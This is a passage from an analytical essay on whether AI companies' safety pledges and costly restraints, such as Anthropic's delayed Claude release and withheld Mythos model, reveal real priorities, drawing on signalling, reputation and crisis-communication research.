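Quek's participants judged threats, whereas AI companies mostly offer reassurance. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassurance is systematically harder to signal. A credible signal has to hurt a dishonest sender, but it need not hurt an honest one. A leader who really would fight loses nothing by staking their reputation on it, because they'll never have to back down. States that want to show peaceful intentions seldom have such a safe option, since disarming makes even a peaceful state easier to attack. Some honest states therefore hold back, which makes them hard to tell apart from dishonest ones.

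A company is in much the same position. It loses little by threatening to match every rival's release if it already plans to do so. To show that it will be careful, it has to hold something back, and less careful rivals may take its customers. In the earlier example, the safety-first company loses 6 by delaying, so if outsiders' trust is worth only 5 to it, it won't delay, and outsiders can't distinguish it from the others. Rosenstock raises the same worry about AI developers, that sacrifices large enough to be informative may prevent them from competing successfully.

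Another obstacle Yoder describes is that a sender's power may grow. A rising state may cooperate because stronger states constrain it, and stop when they no longer can. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply this to whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would never use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They conclude that it would be hard to tell a restrained government from an aggressive one by sacrifices that only convey information. The prize would be so large that an aggressive government would accept almost any ordinary sacrifice while it waited. This is the bottom row of the first table, where everyone delays. They add that a sender's type may itself change, because new people take over or the prospect of power changes those already there.

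Both problems also apply to companies. A company that expects to build the most valuable product in history might see a few months' delay as a small sacrifice for avoiding regulation until the product is built, and its next chief executive might not share the current one's reasons for delaying. Patell and Guest see more promise in sacrifices that would change what an aggressive government could gain later, or in steps that would make the feared act nearly impossible. They admit that such measures are hard to build and may be politically unacceptable.

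### GPT-4's system card and Claude's delay

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four kinds of cost to AI in a 2023 report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. One of their case studies compared two acts that went beyond public statements. OpenAI published a system card with its language model GPT-4, describing the model's risks and what the company had done about them. Anthropic delayed the release of its chatbot, Claude.

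The system card drew on the work of more than 50 outside experts, whom OpenAI brought in to look for ways the model could fail or cause harm, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up*. Imbrie and colleagues found that researchers had received the card well but that it had been less effective as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety. They blamed the release of ChatGPT four months earlier, which had set off a scramble among rivals. Google, for example, had created a "green lane" to get products through its reviews faster. Imbrie and colleagues viewed Anthropic's delay more favourably. By waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product, Anthropic had accepted the loss of possible revenue, which they classed as an installment cost, and had shown its willingness to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT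 seemed to have encouraged.

Spence's condition supports their ranking of the withheld chatbot above the system card. A profit-first company would also have had good reason to publish the system card, since a few dozen testers cost little compared with a major product launch and the result reassures business customers. It would have had much less reason to hold back a working chatbot.

It is less clear how much Anthropic knowingly gave up. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a fairly inconspicuous "research preview" and doesn't seem to have expected such a success. If Anthropic didn't foresee the demand for chatbots either, it thought it was making a much smaller sacrifice than the one we see in hindsight, and a sacrifice shows a company's priorities only as far as the company expected it. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic said it had started to release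 Claude once the model was less far ahead of those already open to the public. That reason fits a wish to avoid speeding up a race better than it fits a product that wasn't ready. But Anthropic gave it after the release had begun. Naming the condition for release beforehand would have been better evidence.

Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper came out, which complicates her role as a judge of the two companies. Futurism, drawing on the New York Times, reported that Sam Altman reprimanded her by email and said the paper put OpenAI at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation. The reported reprimand suggests that Altman thought a reputation for safety was very valuable, and the more valuable that reputation is, the more reason insincere companies have to imitate sincere ones.

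### The model that Anthropic held back

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not put on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and that both attackers and defenders could use this ability. Anthropic gave roughly 50 partners access for defensive work only, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*. Anthropic cannot recover the donation, but the credits probably cost it less than their face value and may win it customers.

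According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the decision. This makes the decision more informative about Anthropic's priorities, because the company can't have been holding back merely to avoid breaking its own rules. It also makes the decision poor evidence that the policy binds anyone, and someone who had read only the policy would not have predicted it.

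Critics thought the announcement was an advertisement. Jim Naureckas, of the media watchdog FAIR, endorsed an argument by Brian Phillips in The Ringer that AI companies are selling a story of revolutionary power. Phillips argued that an invention that might destroy humanity could attract a trillion dollars of investment, while a slightly buggy convenience won't. The timing gave the argument some support. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reported that Anthropic closed a $65 billion funding round in late May, about a week before it filed to go public. Others had already accused the company of using safety as marketing, including Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who spoke of a "veneer of safety".

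In the worked example, publicity of this kind adds to the reward for delaying, and any company that delays can get it. If publicity is worth 8 and trust 10, a profit-first company gains 18 from a delay that costs it 12, a net gain of 6. Naureckas and Phillips may therefore be right about the benefit to Anthropic even if the decision cost it sales.

The danger seems to have been real. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by early June. That answers the charge that Anthropic had invented the threat, but an accurate warning can still be good advertising. A profit-first company might also withhold a dangerous model to protect itself, since customers and governments would blame it for a wave of break-ins. The decision would then show how Anthropic acts when a danger also threatens the company, but not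 what it would do if only outsiders would be harmed.

### When a costly act may have another motive

The main objection to the signalling view is that receivers can see what a sender gave up but often can't tell which aim that served. Yoder counts this among the barriers to reassurance. A company might hold back a model to get publicity, to protect itself, or because it lacks the chips to serve millions of users.

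The most direct evidence for separating these explanations would be documents from before the decision. An internal forecast of large lost sales would show that Anthropic expected its caution to cost it money, whereas a marketing plan built around the danger, or a memo about a shortage of chips, would suggest the opposite. Outsiders rarely see such documents, though courts and regulators sometimes do.

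Outsiders can more easily examine what ended a restriction. When Anthropic first previewed the model, it said that wider access would depend on safeguards. On June 2 it wrote that, to its knowledge, nobody had yet developed safeguards strong enough for general access to such hacking abilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a week later the company put Fable 5, built on the same underlying model, on general sale at double the price of its Opus models. This may not have been a change of mind, because Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, so the public got the new model without its most dangerous abilities. Anthropic accepted that some legitimate work would also be diverted. Only a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers received a version with some safeguards lifted.

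Anthropic kept the hacking abilities restricted after the announcement had already earned its publicity, which counts somewhat against the advertising theory. The high price of Fable 5 also suggests that nine weeks without general sales were expensive, particularly as Anthropic expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Neither fact rules out self-protection. A published standard, set in April, that the safeguards had to meet before release would have been a stronger test. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports a related point from Toner about a later pause at OpenAI. She argued that what matters is whether companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, not whether they delay for a fixed period. Outsiders can judge that only if they know what the bar was before the company met it.

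By September, Anthropic was trying to relax some of the safeguards on Mythos and Fable because customers had complained about refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The complaints show that the safeguards had a commercial cost, which weakens the idea that caution was simply good for business. They also tested Anthropic's priorities. If the company reduced mistaken refusals while blocking as many dangerous requests as before, it gave up no safety, but if it let more dangerous requests through to keep customers, it put sales first. Outside testers could check which happened by sending the same harmful and harmless requests to the models before and after the change.

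Comparing rivals would help most if they faced the same choice and decided differently. OpenAI has also limited its most capable hacking models to vetted researchers and partners, and in September it restricted the release of its Astra model. Both companies were by then preparing to sell shares to the public, so they could have been cautious because they wanted to impress investors or because they feared the consequences of a general release. If restricted release becomes normal for such models, refusing it will reveal more about a company's priorities than adopting it, as with any popular pledge.

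## The reputation view: promises bind because breaking them is punished

A company can publish a promise for free and still lose a great deal by breaking it. In Quek's terms, such a promise is a tied-hands signal. Supporters of the reputation view think many public promises work this way even when no contract or law enforces them.

### When breaking a promise is worth it

Suppose a company has promised not to release any model that fails a safety test, and its new model fails. Releasing it anyway would bring in 100 straight away. The company would then lose 15 every year, because some researchers would turn down its job offers and some customers would go elsewhere. Its choice depends on how much it cares about later years. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of receiving 1 in a year's time. At a discount factor of 0.9 the first year's loss counts as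 13.5, the second year's as 12.15, and so on. The whole series is worth

15 × δ / (1 − δ)

At a discount factor of 0.9, the loss comes to 135, which is more than the gain of 100, so the company keeps its promise. At 0.8, the loss is 60, so the company breaks it. The gain and the loss are equal at a discount factor of about 0.87.

The discount factor falls with the company's impatience and with the risk that the public will forget or the company will not survive. A company that values next year's money at 95% of this year's, and sees a 5% chance each year that the public will forget, has a discount factor of about 0.9. If that chance is 16%, the factor is about 0.8.

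| What happens after the company breaks its promise | Discount factor | Value of the penalty today | Does it keep the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It loses 15 a year for good | 0.9 | 135 | Yes |
| It loses 15 a year for good | 0.8 | 60 | No |
| It loses 15 a year for five years | 0.9 | 55 | No |
| Outsiders have an even chance of finding out; if they do, it loses 15 a year for good | 0.9 | 67.5 | No |

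Even at 0.9, outsiders would have to keep up the penalty for 13 years or have about a 74% chance of noticing the breach. That chance of detection is hard to reach for pre-release commitments, which companies keep or break in private.

The company in this example doesn't have to care about safety. It keeps its promise because breaking it would be bad business, so the promise predicts its conduct without revealing a priority. Outsiders may still learn something from the promise, namely that the company has more to lose from a bad reputation than companies that don't promise. A company with a discount factor of 0.8 that foresaw the choice would do better not to promise, unless it gained more from the promise in the meantime than it would lose from the penalty.

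### Sobel's patient enemy

Reputation also gives the dishonest a reason to behave well for a while. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. Only conduct can show that the other person is reliable, so people become credible by repeatedly providing accurate, valuable information or useful services. An enemy can do this too, and benefits from acting as a friend while little is at stake, then exploiting that reputation when a lie will help the enemy most.

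Suppose a company makes one promise a year for four years. Keeping the promises costs it 1, then 2, then 3, then 100. If it breaks any of them, it permanently loses the public's trust, which is worth 10 a year. In each of the first three years, a profit-first company would save at most 3 by breaking its promise and lose at least 10, so it keeps it. In the fourth year, when it would save 100, it breaks its promise. A safety-first company keeps all four promises, so nobody can tell the two companies apart until the fourth year.

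If 30 of 100 companies are safety-first and the other 70 keep small promises to protect their reputations, all 100 will have perfect records after three years. The chance that a company with a perfect record is safety-first is then still 30%. The record becomes slightly more useful if some insincere companies are too short-sighted or badly run to keep even small promises. If 20 of the 70 are like this, 80 companies have perfect records and the chance rises to 37.5%. Publishing safety reports on time for several years therefore shows that a company is organised and values its reputation, but shows much less about whether it would withhold its best product.

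A good record can even increase the damage if it leads a government to let the company police itself just as its models become dangerous. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), summing up the theory that followed Sobel, write that in equilibrium "early trust-building typically precedes exploitation". Firms, for instance, may build a reputation for quality to attract customers or to exploit them later. This is a finding about models, not a measure of how often real firms do it. Sobel's theory also explains how people can sustain long arrangements without binding contracts. Both results depend on the value of future trust, so outsiders learn most from the largest sacrifice in a company's record and very little from the number of promises it has kept.

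### Do voters punish leaders who back down?

Political scientists have studied audience costs more closely than anyone else, mostly by looking at leaders who threaten war. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, ran experiments within public opinion surveys. Some respondents read about a president who stayed out of a foreign conflict, and others about a president who threatened to use force and then backed down. Respondents judged the second president more harshly. This penalty appeared across a wide range of conditions and was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down.

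However, the two presidents differ in two ways, because one of them both made a threat and failed to carry it out. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, pointed out that some people dislike the threat itself and would disapprove of the president whether or not force followed. They call this a belligerence cost. It can't commit a leader to following through, because the leader has already incurred it before choosing whether to fight or retreat. Only disapproval of inconsistency can do that, and Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may have overstated this disapproval. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) raised the related possibility that respondents might be punishing apparent incompetence rather than damage to the nation's honour.

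The size of the penalty matters as well as its existence. Trager and Vavreck, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011), noted that Tomz hadn't compared the support a leader loses by backing down with the support lost by going to war. They measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war, because a leader who would lose more support by fighting than by retreating still has a reason to retreat. The company in the first example likewise compares its penalty of 135 with the 100 it would cost to keep the promise.

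A company that promises to withhold a model is promising restraint, so an experiment on broken promises of restraint is a closer match. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, tested whether the public would also punish a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then went in. According to PoliSciData's summary of the study, *Threats vs Promises*, presidents lost significant support for both kinds of reversal, but they lost more for abandoning a threat than for breaking a promise to stay out.

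Historians have found much less evidence for this view. Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises between 1875 and 1962, listed in the course notes *Audience costs (Week 7)*. Each involved great powers, at least one of them a democracy, and ended without war. Trachtenberg looked for leaders who had deliberately made it hard for themselves to back down, and for opponents who had noticed. In the Eastern Crisis of 1877–78, for example, the British prime minister, Disraeli, had made no precise commitment that anyone could blame him for breaking. A later forum, *Audience Costs and the Vietnam War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2014), examined two presidents who had publicly vowed to defend South Vietnam. Trachtenberg argued that Kennedy never felt bound by his own rhetoric, and Bronwyn Lewis reached a similar view of Nixon. One commentator, Richard Betts, was only "half convinced"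 that either man was ready to accept defeat.

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) reviewed crises since 1945 and found hardly any in which audience costs played a significant role. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched the leader's words. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that preferred peace punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Leaders also seldom made threats they couldn't escape. They left the time, place and trigger vague, so when they retreated they could say the opponent's act was not the kind they had meant, or that some milder step had fulfilled the threat.

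Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, replied that this caution suggests the penalty is real, since leaders who could break public commitments without being punished would have no reason to avoid making them. Slantchev also found leaders in Trachtenberg's own cases who had been punished. In 1911 the German foreign secretary, Kiderlen, stirred up nationalist feeling during a dispute with France over Morocco, and the government then suffered heavy political damage for what Germans saw as a humiliating defeat.

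The experiments and the histories can both be right. People may well punish a clear breach described in a survey, while real leaders take care never to commit one. Chief executives who set vaguer deadlines in uncertain conditions seem to be doing the same. If so, a company takes a real risk when it commits to a specific test, threshold and date, but very little risk when it promises only to act responsibly.

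### Who could punish a company

These results carry over to companies only in part. Voters judge a president on widely reported matters of war and peace, and they can remove the president at the next election. Nobody elects the head of an AI company, and the people who dislike a broken promise may have no power over the person who broke it. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs require a free press, since the public can't otherwise learn that a policy has failed. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, estimated these costs country by country and found that press freedom and the rules for appointing or removing the executive both help to determine them. Outsiders can similarly ask who would find out if a company broke a promise and who could act on it.

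Employees are often the first to find out when a company breaks a promise. Some joined because of the promise, and the best researchers are hard to replace, so the company has some reason to take a threat to resign seriously. But employees who own shares also profit from an early release, and a safety researcher may stay because every other employer looks worse. Recruits know less and depend on what employees tell them, but they can easily punish a company by taking another offer.

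Customers are a weaker check. A business that buys a coding assistant mainly wants it to work, and may welcome a model that the company had promised to hold back. It has more reason to leave if the breach makes it doubt promises that affect it directly, such as those about handling customer data. Snyder and Borghard's finding about voters probably applies to customers too. Those who never cared about the promised aim won't punish a company for abandoning it.

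Investors want accurate forecasts, and boards are more likely to dismiss chief executives who break promises about results. But investors lose money when a company keeps a promise to withhold a profitable model, so they may even reward the company for breaking it.

Regulators can respond to broken promises with stricter rules, but how much a company fears this depends on politics. In a post on version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) complained that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and now put competitiveness and growth first. A company that believes this has less to fear from governments if it breaks a promise. California's law is an exception because it turns part of a voluntary promise into a legal duty.

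Courts can hold a company to a contract or penalise it for misleading investors or consumers. They are less useful against a general promise about the future, because the company can say it meant the promise at the time and then changed its mind. A plaintiff has a much better case if the company said it had run a test that it never ran.

Employees and recruits are therefore the most likely to punish a broken safety promise, but they can do so only if the promise is clear enough for them to recognise the breach. AI Lab Watch recommended that companies distinguish their plans from their binding commitments, which would help them recognise a breach.

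### A rule that staff can invoke

A promise may also influence decisions inside a company, before outsiders can punish the company for breaking it. For example, a safety team might think a new model needs better protection against misuse. Without a published rule, the team has to persuade managers before each launch that the danger justifies a delay, while colleagues with sales targets argue against it. With one, the team can say that the company has promised not to launch until the protection is ready. Managers who still want to launch must argue for breaking or rewriting the promise, and someone senior has to put their name to that decision. Managers also know about the requirement months ahead and can prepare for it.

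Anthropic calls this an "internal forcing function". It hoped its policy would compel it to treat important safeguards as requirements for training and launching models. After two and a half years, it judged that this part had worked. To meet its own standard for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, it had developed more accurate classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It switched on the full set of safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025.

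This would be a real change of priority, because a rule that strengthens the safety team changes what the organisation gives up when its aims conflict. But the evidence is thin, because it is the company's own assessment and nobody can say what Anthropic would have built without the policy. A company full of people worried about biological weapons might have built the classifiers anyway. Anthropic also wrote that it had added these safeguards "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", so the policy prevailed in a case where following it meant giving up fairly little.

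The 2026 version partly tests how the mechanism works. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it says are not "hard commitments", and promises to grade its own progress. It expects these goals to provide the same forcing function as the earlier policy. Nonbinding goals may do nearly as well if that policy worked by giving teams a shared plan and a deadline, but they will do worse if it worked because a team could say "we are not allowed to launch", since missing a goal doesn't stop a launch. Outsiders could learn something from which goals slip when a product is due.

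### When reputation stops binding

Companies can usually rewrite their own promises. Anthropic says it always planned its policy as a "living document", and a company that lowers a standard before acting below it hasn't broken its promise. If the change seems reasonable enough to cut the penalty from 15 a year to 5, the penalty's present value at a discount factor of 0.9 falls from 135 to 45, and the company gains by rewriting the promise.

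There are good reasons to allow revision, because nobody can write rules for a technology several generations away that will never need changing. Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower and better studies didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic says it applied the safeguards in such cases as a precaution. A less careful company could have used the same ambiguity to claim that its model had not reached the threshold, much as a leader who backs down from a threat says that it didn't cover what the enemy did.

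A promise that a company can revise still has value if weakening it is slow and public. The company could promise to announce any weaker rule six months ahead and to keep the old rule for models already in training. Employees and journalists would then have time to object, and the company couldn't weaken the rule for a model that had already failed to meet it. If the company can change the rule without notice, outsiders should treat the promise as a description of its current plans.

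Outsiders may also blame the industry instead of the company. Suppose five companies are equally exposed and the public can't tell which of them broke its promise. The annual penalty of 15 then falls on all five, so the one that broke its promise loses only 3 a year, worth 27 at a discount factor of 0.9. Its net gain is 73, while its four rivals each lose 3 a year for something they didn't do. If several companies break similar promises at once, customers and staff have nowhere better to go, so even those who know what happened may do nothing.

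Anthropic's 2026 policy lists what the company will do whatever its rivals do separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list makes blame easier to assign, because no rival's conduct can excuse a failure. But the more demanding measures are on the second list, and no company has broken its word if the industry as a whole never adopts them. Independent tests that compare companies by name would help when blame is shared, but not with these industry-wide measures, because no company has promised them.

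The hardest case for the reputation view is a decision so valuable that no later penalty matters. At a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 15 a year deters any breach worth less than 135. If the breach is worth 1,000, perhaps because it lets the company win a race to superintelligence, the penalty has to exceed 111 a year. A company would ignore even that if it expected to become too powerful for anyone to punish, or if it thought a rival was about to win and leave it with no future to protect.

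In theory, such a final decision could also undermine the earlier promises. If everyone knows which promise is the last, they know that an insincere company will break it. Keeping the second-to-last promise would therefore earn the company no trust, so it has no reason to keep that one either, and the same reasoning applies to each promise back to the first. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a small amount of doubt can prevent this. If outsiders think the company might be sincere, an insincere company benefits from keeping that belief alive, so it keeps its early promises, though it loses this incentive as the end approaches.

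AI companies don't know which model will decide the race, or whether any single model will, so they have a reason to protect their reputations through many ordinary releases. That reason weakens once a company's own researchers believe the next model will be decisive, which may happen well before outsiders believe it. Staff who can invoke a rule could still object at that point, because they can act before the release and don't need to rely on later punishment. An outsider might reasonably trust a company's word about this year's model but doubt its word about a model it expects to end the competition.

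## The deception view: promises as a way to deflect pressure

On the deception view, a pledge can be evidence against the organisation that makes it, though people who distrust pledges usually treat them as no evidence at all. Suppose again that 30 of 100 firms are sincere. They have good records, so few critics bother them and only half make a pledge. The 70 insincere firms are under attack, and 80% of them pledge to quieten their critics. Then 15 sincere and 56 insincere firms have pledged, and the chance that a pledging firm is sincere falls from 30% to 21%. For a firm that stayed silent, the chance rises to 52%.

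A pledge that lowered everyone's opinion of the organisation would relieve no pressure, so pledges can keep deflecting pressure only if some listeners take them at face value or have their own reasons to welcome them. For example, a legislator who would rather not fight an industry may accept its pledge as a reason to wait, even without believing it. A specialist can therefore see a pledge as a bad sign even though it satisfies the legislator.

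### Why Germany ignored a true warning

Fearon's work on costly signals grew out of the puzzle of why states go to war when they could both do better by making a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two states dividing $100. Each could fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning, at a cost of $20, so war is worth $30 on average to each of them. Any split that gives each state more than $30 is therefore better for both than fighting.

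Part of Fearon's answer is that each state has private information about its strength and its willingness to fight, and a reason to misrepresent both. If a state could reduce its rival's demands by announcing that it would fight, it would do so whether or not it intended to fight, so the rival learns nothing from the announcement. Fearon shows that in this model an announcement that carries no penalty if false generally does not change the risk of war.

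In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Meanwhile, Germany's chancellor pretended to go along with British proposals for a peace conference, because open support for Austria's plans would have made Germany look like the aggressor. Fearon suggests that, because of this pretence, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until July 29, when it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

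The chancellor's pretence resembles a deceptive corporate pledge more closely than Russia's threat does, because it was a cooperative gesture that delayed a tougher response. Russia's experience shows the harm to honest speakers, since a company that really would withhold a dangerous model can only make the same promise as one that would not. However, Fearon's result applies to announcements that don't affect either side's payoffs, and he notes that reputation can change the result when the parties deal with each other repeatedly.

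### What companies promise when people blame them

Scholars of public relations have studied promises made under attack, mostly to advise the organisations making them. Benoit (1997), in *Image repair discourse and crisis communication*, divides an accusation into the claim that the company is responsible for an act and the claim that the act was offensive. The company can deny the act, evade responsibility, make the act seem less offensive, promise corrective action or ask forgiveness. Corrective action includes a pledge to prevent the act from happening again. After AT&T's long-distance service in New York broke down, for example, the company's chairman apologised, promised to examine its facilities thoroughly and announced plans to spend billions more on reliability.

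In Benoit's theory, what the audience believes matters more than what happened. A promise is one of several ways to change that belief, and a company can make one for reasons unrelated to how it later behaves. Innocent companies make promises too. The maker of Tylenol, a painkiller, successfully denied responsibility for deaths from poisoned capsules but still introduced tamper-resistant packaging. Benoit also warns that a promise can backfire if the company's actions fall short. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Exxon boasted of a "swift" and "competent" clean-up, but newspapers reported otherwise.

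According to situational crisis communication theory, a later approach built on experiments, managers should match their response to how much the public blames the company. Blame is weakest when the company is a victim, as in product tampering, and strongest for human error and misconduct. The recommended responses range from denial to playing the crisis down to compensation and a full apology. A company with a history of similar crises attracts more blame, so it may have to respond to an accident as if it were misconduct. Under the theory, companies should not offer more than the blame requires, partly because people may conclude that the crisis is worse than they thought.

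If managers follow this advice, the most generous promises will come from the companies the public blames most, particularly repeat offenders. An outsider who knows only that a company made a sweeping promise after a scandal should probably think worse of its past conduct. The promise may still be sincere, since a company at fault may have learned more from the accident than anyone else. Among companies that face the same blame, the one that promises more may also be the more serious. Outsiders therefore need to compare a pledge with those from companies in similar trouble.

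### Policies that stay on paper

An organisation can fail to carry out a promise without anyone deciding to break it. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that many organisations adopt formal structures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. The expected department or policy brings legitimacy and resources and improves the organisation's chances of survival, whether or not it helps with the work. They argued that such organisations reduce internal coordination and control to protect their legitimacy, and the formal structure separates from what staff do every day. Sociologists call this decoupling.

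The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson took the idea further. He argued that organisations face demands that no single course of action can satisfy, so they may respond to one group with talk and to another with action. Talk can then replace action, because a company that has announced a climate target may face less pressure to cut emissions than one that has said nothing.

A decoupled safety framework might specify detailed thresholds but give nobody the power to stop a launch. If a company repeatedly sets its launch dates first and receives its safety results too late to change them, the framework probably does not govern its releases.

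In *‘Stakeholder’ Talk Proves Empty Again*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) looked for signs of decoupling in the corporate documents of 136 public companies whose chief executives had signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 pledge to workers, customers and communities. Almost 100 had updated their governance guidelines by the end of 2020, but they generally added nothing that raised the standing of those groups. About 85% of the companies did not mention the pledge in the statements they sent to shareholders the following year. Bebchuk and Tallarita suggest that executives may have wanted to be less accountable to shareholders, or to relieve pressure for laws that would protect the other groups.

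The documents are good evidence that the companies did not expect to change, but weaker evidence of their motives. An executive who thought the company already treated its workers well could have signed sincerely and seen nothing to amend. In that case, the pledge would be a description of the company, accurate or not, and outsiders who took it as a promise of better treatment would have misread it.

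Critics of AI companies call a similar practice ethics-washing, in which talk of ethics improves a company's reputation without constraining it. *Competing visions of ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) analysed 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 used "ethics" or a related word, whereas "safe" and "safety" appeared almost 700 times in 2024 alone. OpenAI had filed 52 research articles under "ethics and safety", but only seven of them mentioned ethics in the text. These counts are weak evidence of decoupling in the company's work, because a company that worked mostly on safety would also write mostly about safety, and counting words can't distinguish it from a company that only talked about safety.

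### Doing just enough to prevent a law

Firms can also deflect pressure by actually restraining themselves. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models firms that regulate themselves to stop consumers from campaigning for a law. Campaigning takes time and money, so consumers do it only if the law would improve matters enough to be worth it. Firms that make some of the improvement voluntarily leave less for a law to achieve.

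Suppose a law would cut pollution by 10 tonnes, each tonne cut is worth 5 to citizens, and campaigning for the law would cost them 20. If firms do nothing, citizens campaign because they would gain 50 for 20. If firms cut 6 tonnes themselves, the law would add only 4 tonnes, worth 20, so campaigning is no longer worthwhile. The firms avoid cutting the last 4 tonnes, which are often the most expensive to remove. Citizens are no worse off in this example, because the 30 they get without campaigning equals the 50 minus 20 they would have had with the law.

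How much the firms cut depends on how easily people can organise. If a campaign cost only 5, the firms would have to cut 9 tonnes to prevent it. At a cost of 40 they would need to cut only 2, and at 50 nothing. The model therefore predicts that firms will act when a law becomes a serious threat but has not yet passed, and will do only enough to prevent it. It also predicts that if the threat recedes, they will abandon whatever they can cheaply reverse.

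Maxwell and colleagues found support for the first prediction in data on toxic chemicals. They measured the threat of regulation by membership of conservation groups, and found that firms reduced their releases when the threat increased. Customers and employees may also have cared more about pollution where those groups were growing, which would give firms a second reason to act. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* includes another explanation, that pollution may be a symptom of inefficient production, so cutting it saves money, but savings alone would not explain why firms acted when the political threat rose.

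In this model the firms do what they say. Deception becomes tempting when a promise alone is enough to prevent a campaign. If citizens believe a promise to cut 6 tonnes next year, the firms avoid the campaign before spending anything. By the time the breach is obvious, the campaigners may have disbanded and would have to go to the effort of organising again.

Modest measures can weaken the demand for a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials in the United States from seeking much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The experiments tested how people react to such programmes, so they don't show why firms join them, but they do show that firms have something to gain.

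The result also makes joint pledges such as the Seoul commitments less reassuring. Companies that wanted to avoid a law would do well to sign together, but sincere companies would also prefer to, because none of them would then lose customers to a less careful rival. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of whether the companies are sincere.

Anthropic's 2026 policy revision partly fits the model, which predicts that a firm will promise less when it sees less threat of a law. The company thought governments were moving slowly on AI safety. But the revision also fits Anthropic's own explanation, that one company can't take on the most demanding measures alone. Amodei's later support for a federal law seems odd for a company trying to avoid regulation, unless the aim was a mild federal law that would block stricter state ones. Anthropic's draft bill would have partly done this,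 though the company later said it would revise the bill. Anthropic's position on a law stricter than its own policy would be better evidence of whether it is trying to avoid regulation.

### Lies, self-deception and later selves

An executive who makes a false promise may believe it. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Liars may give themselves away, have to keep track of both the truth and the lie, and risk retribution if caught. People who believe their own falsehood avoid the first two problems and may be punished less if caught.

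In *Deception and self-deception* (2019), Schwardmann and van der Weele tested part of this theory. They gave 288 people an intelligence test and told half of them that they could later earn €15 by persuading others that they had done well. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of a group of four, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest estimates. Those who expected to persuade others put their chance at 62.0% on average, and the rest put theirs at 57.8%. The gap was barely significant, and it was not significant without one unusually pessimistic person. A second experiment with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%.

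Confidence also helped contestants in the interviews. Beforehand, the researchers gave contestants partly random feedback, so some became more confident by luck. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the interviewers' estimate of that person's chance by about a third of a percentage point. This advantage did not appear among interviewers who had taken a short course in spotting lies, although the researchers had expected it to be larger for that group.

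In similar experiments, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) let people gather information about their own performance. Those who expected to persuade others searched in ways that tended to bring good news, became more confident and were then more persuasive. Outsiders can look for similar behaviour in companies. A company that deceives itself about safety may choose tests its model is likely to pass, limit what outside testers can examine or stop investigating once results look reassuring.

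These experiments concern people's views of their own test scores, which are very different from a company's promises, and the effects are modest. They still weaken the common argument that a promise must be trustworthy because the people making it are obviously sincere. Executives who use a safety promise to raise money and recruit staff have a strong incentive to come to believe it.

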